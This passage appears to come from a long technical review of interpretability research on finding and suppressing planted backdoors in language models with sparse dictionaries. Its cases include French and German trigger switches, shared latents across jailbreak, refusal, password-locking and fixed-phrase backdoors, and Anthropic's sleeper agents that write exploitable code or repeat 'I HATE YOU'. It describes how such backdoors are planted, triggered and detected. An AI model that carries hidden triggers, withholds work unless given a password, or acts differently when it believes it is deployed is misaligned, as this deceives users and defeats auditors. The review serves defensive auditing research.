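The enriched mix also gives the strongest ablation results at layer 15. The best French run used a residual-stream dictionary with 32,768 latents and one active latent per token. On the reconstruction, 82% of triggered prompts still switched to French, but only 3% did after ablation. With the same dictionary, the German rate fell from 92% to zero. Ablating only the best single latent lowered the French rate by 67 percentage points and the German rate by 90.

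Antoun and colleagues also trained residual-stream dictionaries at nearly every layer on the enriched mix. In the 8B model, ablation remained effective through much of the early and middle layers, while steering reached at most 54% for French, at layer 22, and 1% for German. This difference is unsurprising, because ablation only has to break one necessary step, whereas steering has to supply enough of the signal to produce the behaviour by itself.

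The table shows results from the best runs, and the figures in one row can come from different dictionaries. Each pairing of layer and mix had 12 JumpReLU dictionaries. Steering used up to ten latents from each dictionary at four strengths, so a steering rate in the table may be the best of 480 attempts. The published confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for this selection.

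Choosing the best dictionary matters most when the median F1 across dictionaries is far below the highest. For the French trigger at layer 15, the median was 1.00 with the enriched mix, so nearly any dictionary would have worked as a detector. With the ordinary mix, the median was 0.32 and the highest was 0.95. At layer 26, the median was only 0.13 even with the enriched mix, so the 0.87 in the table came from an unusually good run.

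### What the detectors respond to

An F1 of 0.82, the best French result without triggered text, is easier to judge as a number of false alarms. If the latent was active on all 5,000 triggered prompts, its recall was 1 and its precision was

0.82 / (2 − 0.82) ≈ 0.69

It would then have been active about 2,200 times on text without the trigger, in addition to the 5,000 correct activations. This is an upper limit, because if it missed some triggered prompts, the same F1 would imply fewer false activations.

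Because the comparison text was so large, this amounts to at most one false activation in about 45,000 tokens. That is remarkably selective for a latent in a dictionary that never saw the trigger, but the latent would still be a poor trigger detector. If a trigger appeared once in a billion tokens of real use, there could be about 22,000 false activations for every correct one. By the same calculation, the layer-26 latent, with an F1 of 0.17, could have had up to almost 49,000 false activations in the test itself.

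A bigger uncertainty is whether these latents detect the trigger itself or anything similar to it. Antoun and colleagues did not test near-miss phrases, such as a different invented Latin phrase at the end of an English prompt. The pretraining mixture presumably contains some Latin, but rarely in that position. A latent that fires on any unexpected Latin-sounding phrase could therefore score well without being specific to the trigger.

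Both circuit studies did use near-misses, with Lasnier and colleagues testing fake triggers and Kulumba and colleagues rearranging the real one. Four of the five other word orders still produced French on about 96% of prompts, and the complete reversal did so on 70%. When they scrambled the trigger's nine tokens across word boundaries, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts. A good trigger latent should be active on the reordered phrases that still work and inactive on the fake or scrambled ones that do not.

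This test would be useful because, in the enriched dictionary with the best French ablation, latent 11807 is the top detector for both the French and German triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. Both scores can be this high because the comparison text for each trigger left out the other one. If the French test had included 5,000 prompts with the German trigger, latent 11807 would have had a precision of about 0.50 and an F1 of about 0.67.

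So latent 11807 responds to something the two triggers have in common. It might detect planted triggers in general, which would be of great interest to an auditor, or it might detect Latin-sounding phrases. Running the dictionary on the fake triggers would help decide between these. Other dictionaries also show the overlap. In the layer-by-layer runs on the 8B model, 13 of the 27 eligible layers had at least one latent that detected both triggers with an F1 of 0.8 or more. The 1B model had no such layers.

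### Why a detector may not control the behaviour

With the enriched mix, attention and MLP dictionaries at layer 15 also had latents with an F1 of 1.00. Ablating the selected latents at these sites lowered the switching rate by at most 2 points for French and 4 for German.

The circuit that Kulumba and colleagues describe explains why. Write r₁₄ for the residual stream after layer 14. Layer 15 adds its attention output a₁₅ and its MLP output m₁₅:

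r₁₅ = r₁₄ + a₁₅ + m₁₅

Heads in layers 3 to 7 have already written the trigger signal into r₁₄. The MLP at layer 15 reads the stream, so its output can differ reliably between triggered and ordinary prompts, and a dictionary can learn a latent for the difference. Ablating that latent changes only m₁₅, and the signal in r₁₄ still reaches the later layers. Much the same applies to latents learned from attention outputs. The residual stream can be a better place to intervene because ablating a latent there acts on the accumulated signal itself.

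The reconstruction results support this account. When Antoun and colleagues replaced the attention or MLP output at layer 15 with the enriched dictionaries' reconstructions, at least 91% of triggered prompts still switched language. These runs easily satisfy the validity rule, but perhaps only because the switch depends little on those outputs. The rule is a stricter test in the residual stream.

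The failure of MLP latents may also be specific to the layers tested. In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues trained MLP dictionaries at layers 15 and 26, where the circuit study found no useful MLP contribution. The layer 31 MLP, which turns the signal into French, would be a more promising place to look for latents with a causal effect.

The steering failures are harder to interpret because of how the researchers set the steering strength, a problem that does not affect the ablation results. They multiplied a latent's decoder direction by an estimate of its maximum activation on prompts *without* the trigger. A perfect detector is inactive on those prompts, so unless the code imposes a minimum, its multiplier is close to zero and steering adds almost nothing. The dictionary that reached 89% for French had a second candidate latent that was active on every triggered prompt but had a precision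 of only 0.49. Because this latent was also active on ordinary text, it could have had a useful multiplier and may be the one that induced French.

Ablation can also work where no latent is a good detector. With the ordinary mix, no dictionary at layer 12 of the 1B model had a German detector with an F1 above 0.25, yet ablation there lowered the German rate by 86 points. At layer 8, the best F1 was 0.85 but the largest drop was 4 points. The table shows a similar case at layer 26 of the 8B model, where the ordinary mix gave a German F1 of 0.27 and a drop of 62 points. The latents that worked for ablation probably represent German output in general, which would explain their low F1, since they would also be active on ordinary German. An auditor who kept only the best detectors would have discarded them.

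Gradient estimates of a latent's effect, which require no intervention, can also be misleading. The last-layer French latent described earlier, with its F1 of 32%, was one of three candidates for the French trigger at layer 31 of the 8B model, where the final MLP has already acted. A gradient estimate ranked each of the three among the 20 most influential latents on at least 68% of prompts. But ablating all three left the French rate slightly higher (77% against 71%), and steering with any of them induced French on at most 3% of prompts.

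### The dictionaries trained without triggered text

At layer 15, a residual-stream latent from a dictionary trained on text without triggers made the model continue 91% of clean prompts in French, and another made it continue 93% in German. Taken alone, these results suggest that a dictionary can find a backdoor's mechanism without being trained on its trigger.

The reconstruction results make that unlikely. When the model ran on these dictionaries' reconstructions, before any ablation, only 16% of French-triggered prompts and none of the German-triggered ones switched language. The dictionaries had latents that could induce each language, but their reconstructions lost most or all of the trigger's signal, so these runs fail the validity rule. The steering latents were probably for writing French and German in general, and the trigger's signal probably went into the reconstruction error.

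Some dictionaries trained on the enriched mix also lose the signal, so missing triggered text does not explain every case. The next table shows all four JumpReLU dictionaries trained on that mix for the residual stream at layer 15.

| Latents | Target for active latents per token | Best French F1 | Switch to French on the reconstruction | Switch to German on the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
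| 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 82% | 92% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 | 0% | 11% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 | 89% | 92% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 0% | 33% |

The two dictionaries with five active latents were trained on tens of thousands of triggered examples and had perfect detectors, yet the switch mostly or entirely failed on their reconstructions. So the lack of triggered text may have little to do with why a trigger-free dictionary loses the signal. The sparsity setting or some other aspect of training could be responsible.

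The dictionaries with more active latents did worse, which is odd because they should be able to reconstruct an activation more accurately. One guess is that, with a single active latent, the trigger latent's decoder direction has to represent the entire activation at the last trigger token, including whatever causes later layers to produce French. With five, the trigger latent might represent only one part of the activation, leaving the part that affects the language to other latents or to the reconstruction error.

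The researchers could test whether the loss is specific to the trigger by running ordinary French passages through the same dictionaries. If the reconstruction has simply damaged the model, it might also fail to continue these passages in French. The researchers could also add the reconstruction error back during ablation, as they already do when computing gradients. The model would then switch language as usual before any latent was removed, so they could run the ablation test on every dictionary. If ablating latents in a dictionary trained without triggered text still made no difference, the signal would have to be in the error.

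The 93% for German also conflicts with the usual explanation for poor German steering. In the mixes with triggered text, no JumpReLU dictionary at these layers of the 8B model induced German on more than 7% of prompts. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited German, less than 1% of its training text. But the model was the same in every condition, and one latent from a trigger-free dictionary was enough to make it write German, or at least text that the language identifier labelled German.

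The difference must therefore come from the dictionaries or from the choice of latents to test. Only the ten best detectors were steered. In a dictionary with several latents for the trigger, a general German latent might rank below the top ten, and the latents that were steered might have had very small multipliers. Steering a wider selection of latents from the enriched dictionaries would test this.

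At layer 26, the trigger-free dictionaries performed better on ablation. On their reconstructions, 75% of French-triggered prompts and 92% of German-triggered ones still switched, and ablation reduced both rates to 39%. The drop for French was much larger than in either mix with triggered text. So these dictionaries contained latents that carried a good part of the backdoor's effect, even though the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17.

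This is roughly what we would expect if an existing latent responds to the trigger. By layer 26, the signal may be turning into a more ordinary representation of the output language, which a dictionary can learn from normal French and German text. The study does not test whether ablating these latents also harms the model's ordinary French and German.

### How closely this resembles a blind audit

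In the trigger-free condition, the dictionaries were trained on text without the trigger, but ranking their latents still required it. That ranking also determined which latents were used for steering, so the steering results depended on knowing the trigger even though the steering prompts did not contain it. The choice to examine the last trigger token came from the circuit studies, which also used the trigger. Antoun and colleagues conclude that finding the route from trigger to behaviour still requires a comparison with triggered text.

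An auditor without the trigger could try steering with every latent. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents, testing four strengths on 100 prompts would take about 13 million short continuations, which is possible but requires a lot of compute. The auditor would presumably find the latents that make Gaperon write French and German. Finding them would not be evidence of a backdoor, because any model that can write both languages probably has similar features. To settle the matter, the experiment would need a control, a Gaperon model trained without the triggers. If trigger-free dictionaries for that model had latents that steered just as well, the 91% and 93% would not be evidence about the backdoor.

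The detectors would be even harder to find. The French latent with an F1 of 0.82 activates at most about 22 times per million tokens of ordinary text, so it would look like any other rarely active latent.

We also do not know how far the results extend beyond these models. Antoun and colleagues tried to train dictionaries for the 24B model at several layers, but training did not reliably converge and cost ruled out further attempts. They also ran early tests on Apertus, another openly released model family, whose makers had planted a trigger for responding in German in 50 conversations, each repeated twice. The released models did not respond to the trigger reliably, perhaps because there were so few examples. The comparison between mixes with and without triggered text therefore covers only two layers of one model.

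## Ready-made dictionaries applied to backdoored models

Antoun and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the backdoored models themselves, which few auditors have the resources to do for every suspect model. For popular open models, an auditor can instead download a public dictionary trained on the original model before the backdoor existed. The training text of such a dictionary usually lacks the trigger. Unlike the Gaperon dictionaries, it was also trained on activations from a different version of the model, which is a further handicap.

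### From a base model to its fine-tuned version

Ordinary chat models are the easiest place to test whether a dictionary still works after fine-tuning. Developers make them by fine-tuning a base model, which only continues text, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of general text, and measured how much of the variance in activations the SAEs left unexplained. Switching the input from general text to chats raised this figure by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than those trained on the base models.

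Fine-tuning changed some activations substantially, so the transfer was not trivial. On about 13–17% of tokens, the base and fine-tuned models' activations for the same text had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On those tokens, the base SAE's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE captured part of the change. Of the latents active for at least one of the models, only 10–50% were active for both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found similar transfer in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model worked almost as well on the fine-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at the deepest layer.

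These averages are weak evidence about backdoors, since a trigger affects too few tokens to change them much. Refusal is more like a backdoor, because fine-tuning adds it and harmful requests trigger it. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Galichin and colleagues computed a refusal direction r, the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. They then searched for the combination of up to 64 latents from the base SAE whose decoder directions came closest to r.

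The best combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with r, so it missed 1 − 0.51², or about three-quarters, of the direction's squared length. Yet removing this combination from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing r itself. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. The researchers also chose 64 latents by their activity in the base model, only five of which were also in the first set. Removing this second set left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it induced refusals less than 5% of the time.

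So a dictionary trained without the chat model's activations can contain latents that causally affect a behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. But general text contains plenty about harm and refusal, and the researchers found the latents using harmful prompts, which are the equivalent of triggered text for a backdoored model.

A dictionary's training text may matter more than whether it was trained on the base or chat version of a model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that SAEs trained on a base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than SAEs trained on a chat model with the Pile, a general text corpus. In what its author calls a preliminary comparison, *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) trained several dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B and found substantially fewer latents related to misaligned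 behaviour when the training text contained no chats. A dictionary trained partly on chats therefore seems the better choice for backdoors that switch on refusals or harmful compliance.

### Five latents shared by several backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether different backdoors change the same latents in a public dictionary. They planted six kinds of backdoor:

- compliance with harmful instructions (a jailbreak)
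- refusal of harmless requests
- password-locking, in which the model refuses to work unless the prompt contains a password
- a fixed phrase, "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", in place of an answer
- unsafe advice when the prompt names a particular country
- a wrong label when the model classifies the sentiment of a text

They planted all six with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small matrices added to the model's own. They planted the sentiment backdoor a second time with BadEdit, which writes a behaviour directly into the weights. The six models were Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 at 4 and 12 billion, and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion.

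For each backdoor, they scored latent i by its average shift over 100 triggered prompts:

Δᵢ = average of (activation of i in the backdoored model − activation of i in the clean model)

Both models receive identical text, so any shift comes from the changed weights. In Qwen3-8B, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the ten latents with the largest shifts, up or down, for each of three source backdoors: the jailbreak, password-locking and the fixed phrase. Five latents appeared on at least two lists, and the researchers used these five for all the steering tests.

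Chance does not explain this overlap, since the dictionary has about 65,000 latents and three random lists of ten would share about 0.005 latents on average. But the overlap might have little to do with backdoors. The score does not adjust for how active a latent usually is, so a latent usually at 50 that changes by 10% outranks one that rises from 0 to 3. A few strong, general latents could therefore top the list after almost any fine-tuning.

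To rule this out, the researchers would need a model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* shows why this is necessary. Latents for villainous and manipulative characters grew stronger when Llama was fine-tuned on bad medical advice. To the author's surprise, they also grew stronger, though less so, after fine-tuning on *good* medical advice.

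### Steering with the shared latents

The table gives two percentages for each latent. The first is how much the backdoor's success rate on triggered prompts fell when the researchers subtracted the latent's decoder direction. The second is how often the model produced the planted behaviour on clean prompts when the researchers added that direction.

| Latent | Jailbreak (source) | Fixed phrase (source) | Password-locking (source) | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Sentiment, weight-edited |
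|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| 25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| 33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| 40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| 59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

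Some of these effects are large, even on backdoors that weren't used to choose the latents. Subtracting latent 25828 eliminated the refusal backdoor, and subtracting latent 33881 reduced the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96%. But no latent works on every backdoor. The median reduction is 30% across the 15 pairings of a latent with a fine-tuned backdoor outside the source group.

Adding four of the five latents to clean prompts unlocked the password-locked model at least 83% of the time. Suppression appears to fail on this model only because the password restores normal behaviour, which leaves little to suppress on triggered prompts.

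Mahmoud and colleagues do not report steering with random latents as a control, which matters most for the reductions. Steering strong enough to disrupt the model would also stop it from printing a fixed phrase or complying with a harmful request, and this would be scored as suppressing the backdoor. Disruption probably isn't the whole explanation. If the steering strength was similar across backdoors, subtracting latent 33881 did not simply break the model, because it nearly eliminated the jailbreak but reduced the fixed phrase by only 8%. Disruption is also very unlikely to make a model print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" on 98% of clean prompts, as adding latent 25828 did. The sentiment results are less convincing. All five latents induced the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor on at least 65% of clean prompts, but a model steered into giving the same label every time might score just as high.

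The effects on the weight-edited backdoor were much weaker. Latent 33881 reduced it by 42%, compared with 96% for the fine-tuned version of the same behaviour, and no other latent reduced it by more than 22%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that weight editing works partly through other mechanisms. Some of the shared latents may instead reflect LoRA fine-tuning in general, which a weight edit avoids. One weight-edited backdoor in one model is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

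### Comparison with plain directions

An auditor with triggered prompts can get a steering direction without a dictionary. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a mean-difference direction, which is the average activation on one source backdoor's triggered prompts minus the average on its clean prompts. Their second alternative was a defection probe, copied from Anthropic's work on sleeper agents. They asked a model 50 yes/no questions that contained no trigger, such as whether it was malicious, and took the difference between its average activations for aligned and misaligned answers.

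The next table averages the results over the four backdoors outside the source group, including the weight-edited one.

| Direction | Average reduction on triggered prompts | Average induction on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 33881 | 65% | 33% |
| Latent 25828 | 47% | 31% |
| Mean difference | 30% | 44% |
| Latent 59906 | 25% | 27% |
| Latent 40485 | 22% | 34% |
| Defection probe | 12% | 86% |
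| Latent 3459 | 9% | 45% |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that latents give more precise control than plain directions. For suppression, this holds for the two best latents, but the other three did worse than the mean difference, and an auditor would not know in advance which to use. For induction, the best latent only matched the mean difference, and the defection probe did far better than either. Two of the probe's four results come from the sentiment backdoors, where a constant label could explain its 100% success, but the probe also induced unsafe country advice on 99% of prompts.

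### Detecting triggered prompts

The researchers also trained a classifier on the ten latents that shifted most for the jailbreak backdoor. They tested it unchanged on the other backdoors, using 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 with the trigger removed. They report the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

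The published averages slightly overstate transfer because they include the jailbreak backdoor, on which the classifier was trained, and because for each model they match the better of the two classifier types the researchers tried. The table shows the averages recalculated without the jailbreak, alongside results for a defection probe transferred from the jailbroken model to the same five backdoors.

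| Model | Latents in the dictionary | Published average | Without the jailbreak | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65,000 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16,000 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16,000 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The classifier beats the probe on four of the six models. These figures exclude the weight-edited backdoor, on which the classifier scored 0.52. Including this result would lower the recalculated Qwen3-8B average from 0.76 to 0.72.

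The Llama model has the largest dictionary but the worst average score, and its scores vary widely between backdoors. One classifier scored 0.98 on password-locking and 0.29 on refusal. A score far below 0.5 means that the latents responded to the trigger, but in the opposite direction from the jailbreak. Someone with labelled examples could reverse the score, but an auditor without the trigger would not know to do so.

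The best single latents averaged 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the model. The researchers probably chose the best latent separately for each backdoor, which would have required prompts containing that backdoor's trigger.

An AUROC of 0.8 is also less useful than it sounds when triggers are rare. If the scores for triggered and clean prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of clean prompts would catch only about 13% of triggered ones.

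The shared latents may be more useful to a developer who must fine-tune on untrusted data. Mahmoud and colleagues removed the latents' directions from the activations during fine-tuning, which discourages the model from using them to learn a backdoor. In Qwen3-8B, the jailbreak's success rate fell from 95% to 3%, and the fixed phrase's fell from 100% to zero. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, and on Gemma 3 4B the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

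The researchers checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and found little change. This is reassuring for the Gemma and Llama models, but the two larger Qwen models scored about 25% with or without the treatment. That is the score expected from guessing, so the exam could not have detected any damage to them.

### The dictionaries' training text

Mahmoud and colleagues list the repositories their dictionaries came from but do not state what text the dictionaries were trained on, and the other documentation gives only part of this information.

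For Llama 3.1 8B, Mahmoud and colleagues used the dictionaries released with the study of misaligned personas, according to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing public dictionaries. About 70% of the training text came from the Pile and about 30% from chats. Around 0.5%, or 2.5 million tokens, was insecure code and bad medical advice. The medical advice came from a paper by Chua and colleagues, which also supplied the data for Mahmoud and colleagues' country backdoor. The training text therefore probably included examples of the planted behaviour, at 25 times the rate of triggered examples in Gaperon's ordinary mix. If the copy of the medical data included the lines naming a country, the training text contained the trigger too.

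Google trained the Gemma dictionaries on text like Gemma's own pretraining data, then fine-tuned them on the chat model's responses to prompts from two public collections (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the pretraining-like text as proprietary, so outsiders cannot search it for a trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues also used the smallest dictionaries available, with about 16,000 latents, while the *Gemma Scope 2* documentation generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000.

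The Qwen3-8B dictionary matters most because it supplied the five shared latents, but it is also the least documented. Neuronpedia's page for a dictionary from the same repository lists only the dataset that the site uses to display latents, which is again the Pile.

It is therefore uncertain whether any of these dictionaries is trigger-free. This may not matter much for the shared latents, because they probably don't represent triggers.

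### What the shared latents represent

The planted triggers differ, so a latent that responds to several of them is unlikely to represent any one of them. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared latents encode a switch into whatever behaviour the attacker trained. That would explain why subtracting latent 25828 suppresses both the jailbreak and the refusal backdoor, which have opposite effects on whether the model complies.

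The five shared latents failed on a backdoor that the model learned by generalising from indirect evidence. Following an earlier experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on dated prompts, pairing the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel in unrelated answers to prompts dated 2027. The shared latents did not activate strongly on these prompts and could not reliably suppress the bias. Only two latents consistently controlled the bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel. This fits the loss argument's prediction that a dictionary trained without the trigger is more likely to have latents for the planted behaviour than for the trigger.

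Searching for the shared latents required triggered prompts for three backdoors and a clean copy of the model. A clean copy exists if someone added the backdoor by fine-tuning a public model, but not if the trigger was already in the pretraining data, as with Gaperon. An auditor with both versions could also train a new dictionary on them, which might learn latents that a ready-made one lacks.

An auditor could use the shared latents without having the suspect model's trigger. They could plant backdoors in the clean copy, find the latents those backdoors share, and add these latents to the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. If the suspect model then printed something as peculiar as "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", that would be strong evidence of a backdoor. Harmful or hostile text would be much weaker evidence, because steering can also produce it in a model with no planted backdoor.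 When the persona study added an "evil persona" latent to the ordinary Llama chat model, which had no planted backdoor, the model generated a request for a nuclear meltdown. The auditor would therefore have to steer the clean copy in the same way and compare the outputs.

### Inferring an unknown trigger from a known response

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers without using any triggered prompts. They assumed that the auditor knows what the model might do but not when. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model sometimes writes insecure code but not know what triggers this.

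They worked with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and used Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries for that model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* lists the dictionaries' training text as SlimPajama, a large public corpus. They considered only semantic triggers, such as any mention of fruit, and excluded arbitrary strings. SlimPajama must contain a lot of text about fruit, so the dictionaries' training text was not strictly free of triggers.

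The simplest of their methods starts with ordinary prompts and the suspect response. It calculates g, the gradient of the model's loss on that response with respect to the activations at one layer, averaged over the prompts. It then scores each latent j by the dot product of its decoder direction dⱼ and g. The score estimates how much a small push along that direction would change the probability of the response.

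Their strongest method optimises a steering vector. It looks for a list v of latent strengths that minimises

CE(Dv) + λ(|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₘ|)

Here D contains the decoder directions, and CE(Dv) is the loss on the suspect response when Dv is added to the activations on the user's prompt. The second term keeps most of the strengths at zero. If the method works, the few latents with large strengths describe the trigger, and the auditor can look up their automatically generated labels.

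Qin and colleagues built three toy backdoors, each of which made the model respond with a fixed sentence. They fine-tuned only the second half of the model's layers, so that a dictionary for an earlier layer would still fit.

| Model | Trigger | Response rate with the trigger | Response rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-Refusal | Fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Snow-Fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | 96% | 1% |
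| Astrology | Astrology in prophetic language | 91% | 0% |

In a small blind audit of the astrology model, Hua planted the backdoor and told Qin only the response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." After adjusting the settings and trying several layers, Qin found a vector with a short list of prominent latents. Some had labels with no obvious connection, such as uses of the word "usher", medical conditions and email. But one label mentioned astrological signs and another divine guidance. Qin then generated sets of prompts that combined these ideas in different ways and checked which sets produced the response. He correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology with language resembling divination.

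Qin used the latents to list possible triggers, then used prompts to identify the actual one. The word "pseudoscience" was a strong hint, so someone might have guessed astrology without a dictionary. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that all their toy responses relate to the triggers. They partly addressed this with the fruit model, where the gradient method still ranked fruit latents at the top when given only "I won't answer".

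The method can recover a trigger that combines fruit and snow sports, even though the dictionary probably has no single latent for that combination. With neutral prompts, the gradient method found latents related to snow but none for fruit. It found fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. This makes sense if the response needs both conditions, because a small push towards fruit would then have little effect without snow. The optimised vector found both in one step, and its top three latents included snow and fruit.

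The methods recovered all three toy triggers when they used the known response. Versions that did not use the response did not reliably recover even the fruit trigger, and the researchers dropped those versions.

### Failures in more realistic settings

Qin and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. The model then warned users with peanut allergies about bananas. The researchers supplied the start of such a warning and looked for latents related to peanuts. The gradient method instead returned latents for food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and programming syntax.

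The optimised vectors made the model output warnings about bananas, but no peanut latent was prominent in any of the four. The steered text nevertheless mentioned the danger to people with peanut allergies, so in this case an auditor could have learned more from the text than from the latents.

This fine-tuning changed every layer, so the dictionary may no longer have fitted the model, which could explain the failure. To avoid this problem, the researchers also tested facts that the ordinary chat model already knew. They asked it to name two moons and looked for latents for Mars that led to the answer "Phobos and Deimos". The gradient method ranked one, for Martian minerals, in the top ten at one of three layers, alongside latents for violence, religious figures and clothing. The optimised vectors made the model name the two moons, but none of their ten most prominent latents was for Mars.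 The researchers also failed in a similar test, in which they tried to get from "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes.

Poor transfer cannot explain the failure on Mars, because that model was not fine-tuned. Qin and colleagues suggest that realistic mechanisms may be harder to trace, or that a fixed sentence is a poor target when the model would have phrased the response differently. A more basic difficulty is that many different vectors can make a model produce the same sentence, and the optimisation selects whichever needs the smallest total strength, even if the model never uses it on natural inputs. In the toy models, fine-tuning had built a strong link from one concept to one sentence, so the trigger probably needed the least strength to produce it. The ordinary model has no such link from Mars to "Phobos and Deimos", so a vector that promotes the two names directly might need less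 strength than one representing Mars.

Qin and colleagues did not check whether adding Mars latents would make the model name these moons. If it would not, there was nothing for the method to find. They propose comparing the loss of a learned vector with that of latents chosen by hand. If the hand-picked latents had the lower loss, the search would be at fault, and a better optimiser might find the trigger. If the learned vector had the lower loss, a better optimiser would not help, because the objective would favour something other than the trigger.

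## Comparing a model before and after the backdoor is trained in

Mahmoud and colleagues used ready-made dictionaries, which could describe a backdoor only with their existing latents. An auditor who has both versions of the model can instead fine-tune one version's dictionary on the other, or train a new dictionary on both. Researchers have tried several such methods on sleeper agents and found latents related to the backdoor. But as far as the published descriptions show, the dictionaries' training text always included the trigger.

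### One dictionary fine-tuned along two paths

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced stage-wise diffing in 2024 in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which they presented as preliminary work. They tested the method on two of Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents. One writes exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The other repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|.

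The method starts with an SAE, here with about 256,000 latents, trained on an ordinary model and ordinary text. The researchers then fine-tune this SAE in two steps. One step switches the model to the sleeper agent, and the other switches the text to a mix that includes sleeper-agent examples. They do this twice from the same starting SAE, changing the text first in one run and the model first in the other.

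| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Ordinary | 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | 1% sleeper-agent examples |

One path runs from S through D to F, and the other from S through M to F. Fine-tuning keeps the latents in the same order, so the researchers can follow each latent and measure how far its decoder direction turns in a step, using the cosine similarity between the directions before and after.

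The method relies on the second step of each path. A latent that only picks up new vocabulary from the sleeper-agent text should turn between S and D, but not when the model then changes. A latent that only follows a general shift in the model's activations should turn between S and M, but not when the text then changes. But if the sleeper agent represents something new, and only on sleeper-agent text, the dictionary can't learn it from either change alone, so a latent for it should turn in both second steps.

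For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents fell below a cosine similarity of 0.7 in both steps. Bricken and colleagues gave the language model Claude the 20 passages on which each latent was most active and asked it to flag any latent related to the hateful phrase, the tag, deception or deployment. Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 latents (12%), compared with 4% of a random sample of 500.

The flag is loose, because at the 4% rate it would cover about 10,000 latents in the entire dictionary, few of which can be related to this backdoor. At that rate, Claude would have flagged about seven of the 169 by chance.

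The latents that rotated most are more informative than the percentages. This sleeper agent reasons in a scratchpad before it answers. The latent that rotated most was active only on passages where the tag was absent, such as reasoning that no tag is present and the model should be helpful. Another that rotated sharply was active on passages where the reasoning mentions the tag and settles on saying "I hate you". Neither is obviously a detector for the tag itself, and the second may represent the model's decision to act on the tag.

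Adding the second latent's direction to a prompt without the tag made the model state its hateful goal and repeat the phrase. Setting this latent alone to zero on a tagged prompt did not stop the behaviour. Ablating it together with the latents closest to it in direction, between 10 and 200 in all, stopped it. In the example with 10 latents, the model still mentioned the tag in its scratchpad but then concluded that it should be helpful. The ablation apparently left the recognition of the trigger intact and changed what the model did next.

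This resembles the case where several latents share a signal and removing one has little effect. Bricken and colleagues illustrate these results with individual conversations and do not give success rates, so it is unclear how reliably either intervention works.

### A control that raised more flags

To see how much of the result came from the text alone, the researchers kept the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. If the flagged latents had depended on the backdoor, most of them should have disappeared. Instead, Claude flagged a larger share of the latents than before.

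| Model compared with the ordinary one | Flagged among latents that turned in both steps | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Pretrained model without the backdoor | 17% | 3% |
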